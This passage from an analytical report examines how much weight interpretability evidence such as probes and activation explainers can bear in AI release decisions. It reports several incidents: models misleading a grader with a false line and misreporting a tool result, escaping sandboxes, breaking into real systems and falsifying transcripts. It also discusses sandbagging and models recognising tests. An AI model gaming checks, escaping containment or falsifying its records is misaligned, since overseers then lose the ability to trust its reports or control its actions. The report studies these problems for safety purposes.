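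Testing on new topics can catch some other spurious explanations. A probe trained on lies about geography and history should also work on lies about medicine. But if every lie still comes from a role-play prompt, changing the topic won't reveal whether the probe is detecting role-play instead of lying.

Researchers should also repeat interventions on new prompts. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) used the same kind of sentence to study sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 that respond to particular names. With new names and reworded prompts, the features responded in much the same way, but they had much less effect on the model's answers. Rewording barely changed the effect of one attention head, which went from 1.02 to 0.96, where 1 means that copying the head's output fully restores the right answer. Even on the original prompts, the model was still correct 98% of the time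 with 15 of the features switched off. The study covers only one small model and one task, but it shows that a feature that still detects a concept may no longer have much effect on the model's answers.

Model organisms, which are models with a deliberately planted flaw, allow a more direct check. A probe for that flaw should activate on the model organism but not on a copy that received similar training without the flaw. If it activates on both, it may be detecting traces of the extra training. A probe that passes this test may still miss flaws that nobody planted.

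### Checking a claim about deception

Suppose researchers use a neural-network probe and report finding a "deception" signal in a chat model. The probe classifies 95% of held-out examples correctly, and a UMAP plot shows two distinct clusters. The plot adds little evidence, so the checks below concern the probe, starting with those that take the least work.

1. Decide what the claim is. If the researchers only want a monitor, they need to know how many lies it catches and how many false alarms it raises on realistic new examples. To claim that the model itself represents deception, they need the other checks as well.
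2. Test new topics and matched examples. If accuracy falls to 55% once the data include honest role-play, the probe has mostly learned to detect role-play.
3. Give each scenario a random label and retrain the probe. If it scores 90% on new examples from the same scenarios, it can memorise scenarios, and the original 95% is weak evidence. A smaller probe may be more selective.
4. Try simpler explanations. Train a linear probe on the same activations, the neural network on activations from an untrained model, and a classifier on the text alone. If the linear probe reaches 94%, there is little reason to call the signal nonlinear. If the text classifier does as well, the probe may not have found anything that a reader of the transcript would miss.
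5. Change the activations to lower the probe's score, and see whether the model lies less on new prompts. Compare this with random changes of the same size, and remove any part that later layers ignore. If the model lies just as often, the probe may still be a good detector, but the researchers haven't shown that the model uses the signal.
6. Run the probe on model organisms trained to lie for different reasons, and on similar models trained without the lies. If it finds only one kind of lie, the researchers should name that kind in their claim instead of calling the signal "deception".

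## How has evidence from inside models been used in release decisions so far?

No developer is known to have stopped or delayed a release because of evidence from inside a model. Most of the public record comes from Anthropic, which has used such evidence to trace faults to their causes and to estimate how often its models suspect they are being tested. But when Anthropic has restricted a model or changed a risk rating, it has cited the model's skill at cyberattacks or things a model had done.

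The record consists mainly of system cards, risk reports and outside reviews of those reports. A system card accompanies a new model and describes the tests its developer ran before release. In a risk report, the developer argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and outside organisations sometimes review that argument. These documents give results and conclusions but little of the discussion in between, so evidence from inside models may have influenced some decisions more than the documents show.

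### Two faults in Claude Opus 4.6

During training, early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. In the audit before release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which puts activations into words, to see what the model represented before it switched languages.

In one case, the model replied in Russian to an English message that mentioned vodka. According to the NLA's explanations, the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was really a native Russian speaker. The explanations mentioned Russian at tokens before "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed that word to "champagne", which suggests that the word didn't cause the switch.

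NLAs invent many details, so a mention of Russian is weak evidence by itself. The researchers took five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted how often each language appeared in the explanations. The language of the eventual reply appeared well before the model wrote in it, while other foreign languages almost never appeared, which would not happen if the NLA mentioned languages at random.

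The pattern suggested that some training prompts had been translated into English while their replies were left in the original language, such as Russian. A model trained on such pairs can predict the language of the reply only by guessing the user's native language from whatever traces survive the translation. The researchers later found training data of this kind.

This is the most convincing of the published cases, because the faulty data exists whether or not anyone trusts the NLA. Proving that the data caused the switching would take another training run without it. Someone who read only the transcripts might also have suspected a translation error, since the language was visible in the replies. From the explanations, the researchers also learned that the model chose a language long before replying, apparently because of a guess about the user, so they knew what sort of data to look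 for.

The other fault appeared in an automated audit of the model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored tool outputs that were wrong or surprising. In one case, it reported 491 without mentioning that the rigged tool had returned 492. The model had been told to report results accurately, and also that the user could not see the tool's output for security reasons, so a real user could not have noticed the discrepancy.

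This looks like a lie, and whether it was one matters for a release. A model that plans to mislead users about its tools may also mislead them about other things, while relying too heavily on its own arithmetic is a narrower fault. The NLA's explanations and the attribution graph both favoured the narrower fault, in which the model fell back on an answer it had already worked out.

Neither method could rule out that the model intended to deceive. Even if it did not, it had broken an instruction to report accurately. The internal evidence changed the diagnosis, and therefore the likely remedy, but the inaccurate reporting was still a fault.

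### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, describing the model as its most capable yet. It was the first Claude model whose alignment Anthropic tested for 24 hours before making it available in agentic tools inside the company, according to *Section 4a*, part of a set of online notes on the card. The team involved included interpretability researchers. The 24-hour test was planned, so it wasn't a delay caused by evidence from inside the model, but it meant the team could consider such evidence before anyone at the company could use the model as an agent.

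In one transcript from the model's training, the task forbade macros, which are shorthand commands that expand into longer code. The model used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. Nothing in its written output explained why, but the NLA's explanations described the model as thinking about a grader and treating the line as a way to mislead that grader.

Anyone who read the script closely could have seen that the line was false. The NLA supplied a motive, which is much harder to verify. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a related claim by editing explanations so that a reward for even numbers became a penalty. They did this in Opus 4.6 on an artificial task, so the test shows that a model can respond to an unmentioned reward but doesn't confirm what Mythos Preview was doing with the macro.

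Anthropic also used a sparse autoencoder, trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same set of notes, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Features for concealment and rule-breaking were regularly active while the model did something it shouldn't, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes an example of the model's misbehaviour, in which an earlier version escaped from a restricted environment and then publicised the exploit on public websites.

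A feature that is active during a bad action may not have caused it. The feature could have been restraining the model, but too weakly to prevent the action, or it could simply represent that the action is wrong. *Overview*, again from the notes, reports that positive emotions made Mythos Preview act impulsively, with less deliberation, while negative emotions made it more cautious. If guilt works like the other negative emotions, suppressing it because it kept appearing in bad transcripts could make the model more reckless.

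Internal evidence also helped Anthropic judge how far to trust its behavioural tests. By its estimate, the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural audit. *Evaluation Awareness*, a further page of the notes, gives a breakdown by turn of the conversation:

| Signs that the model suspected a test | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
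| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Written signs only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Reading only the text would have revealed suspicion in 1.1% of turns, compared with 7.6% when clear internal signs are also counted, so most of the apparent suspicion was unspoken. The table also shows a weakness in the internal method, which found clear signs in only about a quarter of the turns where the model voiced suspicion (0.3% of all turns, out of 1.1%). These figures don't show whether the method missed a similar share of the unspoken cases or did better on them.

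Anthropic considered the 29% low enough that, together with other evidence, it could claim "a reasonably comprehensive understanding" of how the model behaves in unusual situations. The internal evidence counted in the model's favour because it supported the tests Anthropic's assessment relied on. The card's notes don't include a figure that would have been too high.

Anthropic initially withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of what it could do for attackers, not because of evidence from inside the model. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos* that general access would have meant a "cornucopia" of previously unknown vulnerabilities in nearly all important software. A model with the same skills would have posed the same problem even if its internals had shown nothing concerning.

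### What moved the risk rating

Anthropic rates the risk that a misaligned model, one with aims or habits its developer did not intend, will cause a catastrophe. It raised this rating from "very low" to "low" in 2026.

In June, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware these actions were "transgressive" while taking them. Anthropic also found significant rates of test awareness and of reasoning about being graded, including some that the model did not verbalize.

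On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation within the British government, published a report on Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

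The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, changes the risk rating to "low rather than very low". Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It does not cite a reading of the model's internals, although the June finding had pointed to the same kind of problem, a model that oversteps and in some sense internally registers that it is doing so. Citing the incidents is understandable, because people can tell that a model has interfered with a real organisation without interpreting its activations.

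The structure of Anthropic's argument also limits what an internal finding can do. The *Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic published in August makes eight claims about misalignment. They include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that safeguards are likely to limit the damage if something goes wrong. The claim closest to interpretability is that a severe, pervasive and so far undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic gives four reasons for it:

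- Earlier Anthropic models did not turn out to have such a problem.
- Anthropic has experience with training processes deliberately designed to produce misalignment.
- The processes that produced the current models are somewhat unlikely to have caused it.
- The alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

Evidence from inside the models is used mainly in the last of these, alongside a much larger set of behavioural tests. A worrying internal result would therefore weaken part of one reason for one claim, although it could also affect others, for example by showing that a model hides what it can do. Anthropic notes, among other limitations of the argument, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that some misalignment that appears only in certain situations may be harder to find than it expects.

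The rating has stayed at "low" since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 22, carries it over from the August report. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November, assesses how the risk from misalignment has changed since an earlier assessment and again rates it "low". Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews each new system card at length, tentatively agrees with that rating. But in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he complains that Anthropic's judgements about whether a new model crosses a risk threshold are "ultimately" a matter of "vibes", because the company gathers a lot of data without saying what result would have led to a different conclusion.

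It is unclear how much internal evidence contributed to the rating for Mythos 5.2. One measurement, of test awareness, was worse than for earlier models. An investigator with interpretability tools looked for signs of test awareness in each transcript from the behavioural audit, and a judge scored them from 1 to 10. Scores of 2 to 5 meant that the signs were weak or unconnected to anything the model did, and scores of 6 or more meant that the awareness had shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic's last three releases, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, were all rated "low", so the increase was evidently not enough to change the rating.

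*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that readers most need to know how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, which the figure doesn't show. Suppose an audit has 100 transcripts and test awareness shapes a choice in 43 of them. If the awareness stopped the model from doing something harmful in all 43, the audit has missed 43 harmful acts. If it only led the model to explain itself more fully, the audit has missed none. The figure would be 43% in both cases. It also can't be compared with the 29% for Mythos Preview, which counted transcripts where the model considered that it might be in a test, whether or not this affected what it did.

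On November 9, Anthropic released one model in two forms, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards. As with Mythos Preview, Anthropic restricted access because of what users might do with the model.

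### What outside reviewers have examined

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk arguments. Its first such review in 2026 covered the report on whether Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR received an unredacted copy and other materials, and reviewed a February 11 version followed by a revised version from March 3. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence "generally clearly represented", though it wanted further analysis in some places. This finding concerns how Anthropic presented its evidence and reasoned from it, which is different from repeating the measurements inside the model.

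In May, METR (2026) reviewed only the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with models automating AI research. The argument in that part is mostly about what the models can do.

In October, METR questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk reporting, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* on October 27. By then Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 with ratings that relied on the August report. A review this late can improve the next report or embarrass a developer into changing course, but it can't inform those releases.

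### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts. On December 3, 2026, the team announced that it now prioritises work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) lists the two main applications as detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues to research how models think and generalise.

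One reason for the change is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This works only if the model needs to write its reasoning down. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. If a model can plan in its activations alone, a monitor that reads the text may find nothing wrong.

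The UK AISI has reached a similar view from its own pre-release testing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute expected when it warned about this in May.

The other reason is the need to explain incidents. After Mythos 5 went beyond its test at the institute, people wanted to know what the model had been "thinking" when it acted, and Lindsey considers such questions a natural use of interpretability. His team put significant effort into investigating that incident, and into a second investigation of other cybersecurity incidents. In both, as with the Russian replies, researchers started from behaviour someone had already noticed. Monitoring for unspoken misalignment is more ambitious because it has to use internal evidence to detect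 the problem in the first place.

The change also makes internal evidence more likely to come up in future release decisions, because there will be more of it and it will concern current models. Lindsey's announcement commits the team to a kind of work rather than reporting results, and it does not specify what finding would delay a release.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and governments

In its public accounts, OpenAI emphasizes written reasoning much more than activations. It has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey cites this finding in support of Anthropic's change of direction.

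Investigators examined a July 2026 incident without evidence from inside the models. OpenAI's agents had escaped their sandboxes while running a cybersecurity benchmark and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, working from about 1,300 transcripts, the agents' written reasoning and a message board the agents had used. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that the agents had looked into how to falsify their transcripts, and that METR found small but successful falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

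Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none. METR also could not query the main model, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. The absence of these words is reasonable evidence that nobody used the model's internals in this investigation, but it doesn't show that OpenAI never does so. The model was a research system not intended for production, so there was no release decision to make.

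OpenAI drew a different lesson from the incident, concluding that monitoring written reasoning, which it has since started doing, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If that is right, a simpler method would have been enough in this case, had it been in use.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction a year before Anthropic's. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), it announced that it would move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems directly. Henry quotes the team's assessment that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", meaning those that involve large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning. As an example of the practical approach, Google DeepMind researchers built probes that read Gemini's activations to detect users who want help with cyberattacks.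 These probes protect a model after its release, so they provide little evidence about whether the model itself is safe to release.

Among governments, the clearest public example is Britain, where the UK AISI tests models before release and studies how well monitors can oversee them. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical monitor as one AI model reading another's actions and written reasoning, so internal evidence is not the standard method there either. The institute's tests are not a condition of release. In September, Anthropic for the first time released a model, Mythos 5.1, without submitting it to the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). It is less clear whether regulators with legal powers would ask for evidence from inside a model, or how they would treat it.

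## How much weight can such evidence bear in a decision to deploy?

Evidence from inside a model can justify delaying a release more easily than going ahead with it. One confirmed finding is enough to show that a model has a problem, but a search that finds nothing is evidence of safety only if the method would probably have found a problem if there were one. For deception, nobody knows how likely a method is to do so.

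### Alarms and clean results

Suppose a developer thinks a new model has a 10% chance of having a serious hidden flaw, and runs a test that wrongly flags 1% of sound models. How much the result should change that estimate depends on the test's *sensitivity*, the share of flawed models it detects.

| Sensitivity | Chance of a flaw after an alarm | Chance of a flaw after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
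| 90% | 91% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 85% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 53% | 9.2% |

In the bottom row, if 100 of 1,000 such models are flawed, the test flags 10 of them and 9 of the 900 sound ones, so 10 of the 19 flagged models are flawed. The other 981 models pass, and 90 of them are flawed. A flag from this very poor test would still be a good reason to investigate, but a pass would lower the estimated chance of a flaw only from 10% to about 9%.

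In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR agreed that Anthropic's assessment, which included interpretability work, had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. But it was "Uncertain" about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals. METR's main disagreement was about how sensitive the assessment was, because the model might have recognised the tests and the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour. METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet have that evidence from public use.

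Behavioural tests have the same weakness. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) analyses what a limited number of tests can establish about a model that can tell when it is being tested. Two models could give identical answers in every test and behave differently after release. Their activations might still differ, but researchers would have to recognise the difference. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) doubts that researchers could rigorously prove that a model contains no mechanism for deception. They might have missed it, and nobody knows whether understanding 90% or 99.99% of the model would be enough.

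### Ten bad transcripts in a million

Many detectors check individual transcripts rather than whole models. If the behaviour they look for is rare enough, nearly all the alarms from even an accurate detector will be false.

Suppose 10 transcripts in a million contain deception, and a detector catches 90% of deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It would catch 9 of the 10 deceptive transcripts and wrongly flag about 10,000 honest ones. A reviewer would therefore find one real case in roughly every 1,100 alarms.

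The detector is still useful, because without it the reviewer would find one real case in every 100,000 transcripts. A second detector with the same error rates would reduce the 10,000 alarms to about 100 false ones and 8 real ones, if the two detectors' errors were independent. If both flag role-play as deception, far more false alarms will remain. It therefore makes sense to follow up with a different kind of evidence, not a second probe trained on the same examples.

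Anthropic faced a similar problem in 2026, when it looked for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that this first scan flagged. The search found four incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about, though an earlier, narrower search had missed one of them. These scans used text rather than activations, and most of the flagged transcripts were suspected only of internet access. But a detector that used activations would also have to pick out a few real incidents from a very large number of transcripts.

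### No detections in 3,000 samples

Now suppose a developer checks 3,000 transcripts and finds no deception. If deception occurs at a rate r and the detector has sensitivity s, the chance of finding nothing is

(1 − s × r)³⁰⁰⁰

The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%. A good approximation is

r = 3 / (3,000 × s)

With a sensitivity of 50%, the bound is 0.2%. If the true rate were any higher, the developer would have had less than a 5% chance of finding nothing. At a rate of 0.2%, a model that handles a million conversations a day would deceive users in 2,000 of them.

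The bound is inversely proportional to the detector's sensitivity. It would be 0.1% for a perfect detector, 2% for one that catches 5% of cases, and 10% for one that catches 1%. If the detector can't recognise the relevant kind of deception, a clean result sets no bound.

The calculation also assumes that the samples are independent and resemble ordinary use. If the 3,000 transcripts are 100 near-identical runs of each of 30 scenarios, they count as closer to 30 samples, and the bound rises to about 19%. If the model deceives people only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, more test transcripts won't help detect it.

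Showing that a behaviour is very rare takes a lot of data. To bring the bound down to ten in a million, the developer would need 600,000 clean samples at the same sensitivity. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the developer would also have to investigate and dismiss about 6,000 alarms without dismissing a real case by mistake.

### Why nobody knows the sensitivity

Developers can estimate a detector's false-alarm rate from ordinary conversations, because nearly all of these should be honest. To measure its sensitivity, they need cases where they know a model is deceiving someone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack suitable examples of *strategic deception*, in which a system systematically tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something.

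Such examples are hard to find because calling something strategic deception is a claim about what the model believes and wants. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play might be trying to mislead its owner, or might have learned that whining gets the door opened. Smith and colleagues discuss a similar case in a language model trained to summarise loan applications. The model was rewarded for favouring certain nationalities but penalised for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically, which the monitor didn't catch. The model could have planned this or merely acquired a habit, so it is unclear whether a good deception detector should flag it.

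Researchers often get models to say false things by giving them a character to play, but the statement may then be fiction rather than deception. The prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini, in a fairly plausible setting, that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. If the prompt had changed Gemini's belief about its identity, Gemini was mistaken rather than lying when it said it was Qwen.

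Model organisms solve only part of this problem. Researchers know which behaviour they trained into the model, but not whether it learned to deceive deliberately or just to respond automatically to a cue. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. A detector that works on this model might fail on one that deceives people deliberately. Written reasoning that states an intention to deceive can provide clearer examples. But a detector tested only on those examples might be detecting the stated intention, and would then miss a model that doesn't write its intention down.

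Natural cases of deception are rare and can be just as hard to label. In the most serious of four incidents Anthropic investigated, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository while writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased, but found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of being dishonest. The interpretability results only "weakly" suggested a mismatch between what the model wrote and its internal state, and Anthropic put more trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions. So even a harmful, confirmed and closely studied incident is not a clear example of deception that could be used to test a detector.

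Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple lies might also detect strategic deception, but say this can't yet be tested. They argue that developers need evidence that a detector works on strategic deception before its output can justify costly steps, such as pausing a deployment. The lack of such evidence limits what either an alarm or a clean result can justify. Training a model against a detector can also teach the model to evade it.

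### An auditing game

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested how well auditors could detect sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities. A red team prepared five models and knew which ones were sandbagging. It had trained two to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that the ability was still there. The other three performed normally. Some models also had harmless quirks, such as using too many double negatives, meant to confuse the auditors. A blue team of auditors then had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

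In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use linear probes for deception. It classified one of the five models correctly, whereas calling every model innocent would have got three right. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three innocent models of sandbagging.

The probes did better than the text-only methods and indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models on many of the tests. But the planted quirks also made them raise false alarms on models that weren't sandbagging, and the team found the results hard to calibrate and trust. The team had some correct internal evidence but couldn't tell it apart from the misleading evidence.

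In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so improvement did not prove sandbagging. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly. For a release decision, the training may be more useful than the classification. A developer who wants to know whether a model has a dangerous skill can measure the skill after training, without knowing whether the model was hiding it.

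Developers can't get a sensitivity for the calculations above from the game. It involved few models and one blue team, and Taylor and colleagues say that they can't estimate detection rates from it. The red team also trained the behaviour in directly, which might make it harder to find than sandbagging that arises by accident. But a password-locked model's performance may be easier to restore than that of a model that underperforms in pursuit of a goal. Several other methods, including sparse autoencoders, looked promising after the game, but the researchers already knew the answers by then.

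### What researchers expect from interpretability

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes for something like an MRI scan for AI, with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would scan a model, treat any problem through training, and scan it again. He mainly argues that many of the risks of AI come from its opacity, because developers struggle to predict or rule out harmful behaviour when they don't understand a model's internal mechanisms. He adds in a footnote that a model's outward behaviour is unreliable evidence about deception, much as asking people whether they are terrorists is an unreliable way to find them. He expects such scans to become a key part of how developers test and deploy the most capable models.

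A scan like this could support a release because its sensitivity would be high. But researchers would still have to demonstrate that sensitivity, and they lack the known cases of deception needed to do so. Amodei set Anthropic a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, and expected the full version of the scan within five to ten years. Anthropic reported in its 2026 investigation that its auditing before release had not indicated misalignment as severe as it found in the four incidents. Amodei also thought it was too early to require scans by law, because it was unclear what companies should have to do. The Federation of American Scientists warns in *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* that policymakers will face difficult choices if very capable systems arrive before reliable ways to understand them.

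In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues for a more modest aim, which is to judge methods by whether they help with a measurable task and to try the simplest methods first. The main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, computed from a single pair of prompts, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple vector.

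This result was valuable because it showed that the 0% was not a reliable sign of safety. It doesn't establish the true rate in ordinary use, and the steering could have had side effects, a difficulty the team acknowledges for this kind of work. Still, an internal method made a clean behavioural result less convincing without a complete explanation of the model.

The team also recognises that a measurable task can be a poor substitute for the real problem. A lie detector that reacts only to explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could do well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, objects that judging research by such measurements will crowd out work that improves understanding. A reply to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories. That is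 a reasonable argument for funding basic research, but a developer deciding whether to release a model this month needs methods that already work.

Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, sees interpretability as one layer of protection among several. Nanda thinks that, without a major breakthrough, neither internal nor behavioural methods are likely to become highly reliable safeguards against an AI far more capable than people. Using both can still help if they fail in different cases. If two methods each miss 20% of flawed models and their failures are independent, only 4% escape both, but if they miss the same models, the second method adds nothing. A probe might catch a model that recognises a behavioural test and behaves well during it, though a model with an unfamiliar kind of flaw might evade both methods.

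Sceptics doubt that detailed explanations of a model will ever be much use. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that nobody can compress terabytes of numbers into an explanation short enough to understand without losing the unusual cases, where risks often arise. It also cites the field's poor record. In one project on a 70-billion-parameter model, researchers spent months finding the components involved in a single task, and the explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

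The point about unusual cases is a strong objection to using a short explanation as proof of safety, but a weaker one to using internal evidence as a lead to investigate, because a lead only has to be right about the case at hand. The commentary's claim that interpretability has produced almost no returns predates the work that traced Claude's replies in Russian to faulty training data. The alternative the commentary recommends, studying and changing patterns of activity across many neurons, also relies on a model's internals.

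Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* questions whether internal evidence would lead to a pause. Suppose a well-tested method indicates that a model's action is deliberately harmful, but people can't see the harm even after an explanation. Redwood Research doubts that decision-makers would accept the losses from withdrawing the model. It expects internal evidence to help mainly by leading researchers to bad behaviour that people can understand, or by supporting one interpretation of bad behaviour they have already seen. If so, the practical advantage of finding a problem over getting a clean result depends on whether researchers can connect the problem to behaviour that people can see and understand.

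Nanda similarly argues in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that when a model puts a serious security flaw in monitoring code, it may be confused rather than hostile, and nobody will respond properly without a rigorous account of what happened and why. Nanda considers this a tractable problem for interpretability researchers.

### Matching the evidence to the decision

How strong the evidence needs to be depends on what the developer plans to do with it and what a mistake would cost.

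| Use | What the evidence needs to show | Can current methods provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a hypothesis | A specific possibility that researchers can check in another way | Yes |
| Directing tests | Where to look, with better results than the same effort would give without it | Sometimes |
| Triggering a pause | A confirmed problem, or an alarm that meets a standard set in advance | Yes for some confirmed problems, but rarely from a detector alone |
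| Supporting a claim of safety | A clean result from a method with known, high sensitivity to the problem | Not for strategic deception |

When a hypothesis is false, researchers lose only the time they spend checking it, so an NLA explanation can be worth reading even if many of its details are false. But using internal evidence to choose tests leaves less time for other tests, so a fair comparison is with a team that has the same total time but no access to the model's internals.

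A pause is expensive but reversible, which is a reason to accept weaker evidence for a short pause to investigate than for abandoning a model. Pausing for every alarm would still make no sense if only one in 1,100 is real. Developers could instead agree beforehand which result would trigger a pause, how they would confirm it and who would decide. Redwood Research suggests that internal evidence could trigger such commitments even where it would not persuade everyone on its own. Setting the rule in advance would also make it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. In its review, METR criticised Anthropic for not saying, even roughly, what frequency or kind of misbehaviour would be incompatible with its conclusion.

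Claims of safety need the strongest evidence because a mistake could be impossible to reverse. Suppose that releasing a flawed model would do 50 times as much harm as a pause that reveals and fixes the flaw. The pause is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a flaw is above 2%. In the example with a 10% chance at the start, a clean result from a test with 90% sensitivity lowers the chance to 1.1%, which is low enough to release the model. If the sensitivity is only 50%, the chance is still 5.3%, and the pause remains worthwhile. A developer who doesn't know the sensitivity therefore can't tell whether a clean result justifies release.

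Internal evidence can support narrower claims when developers have plenty of known examples. They can write or collect thousands of requests for help with cyberattacks, measure how many a probe catches, and make a reasonable claim about how well it protects a model against similar requests. They cannot yet do the same for a model's intention to deceive them.
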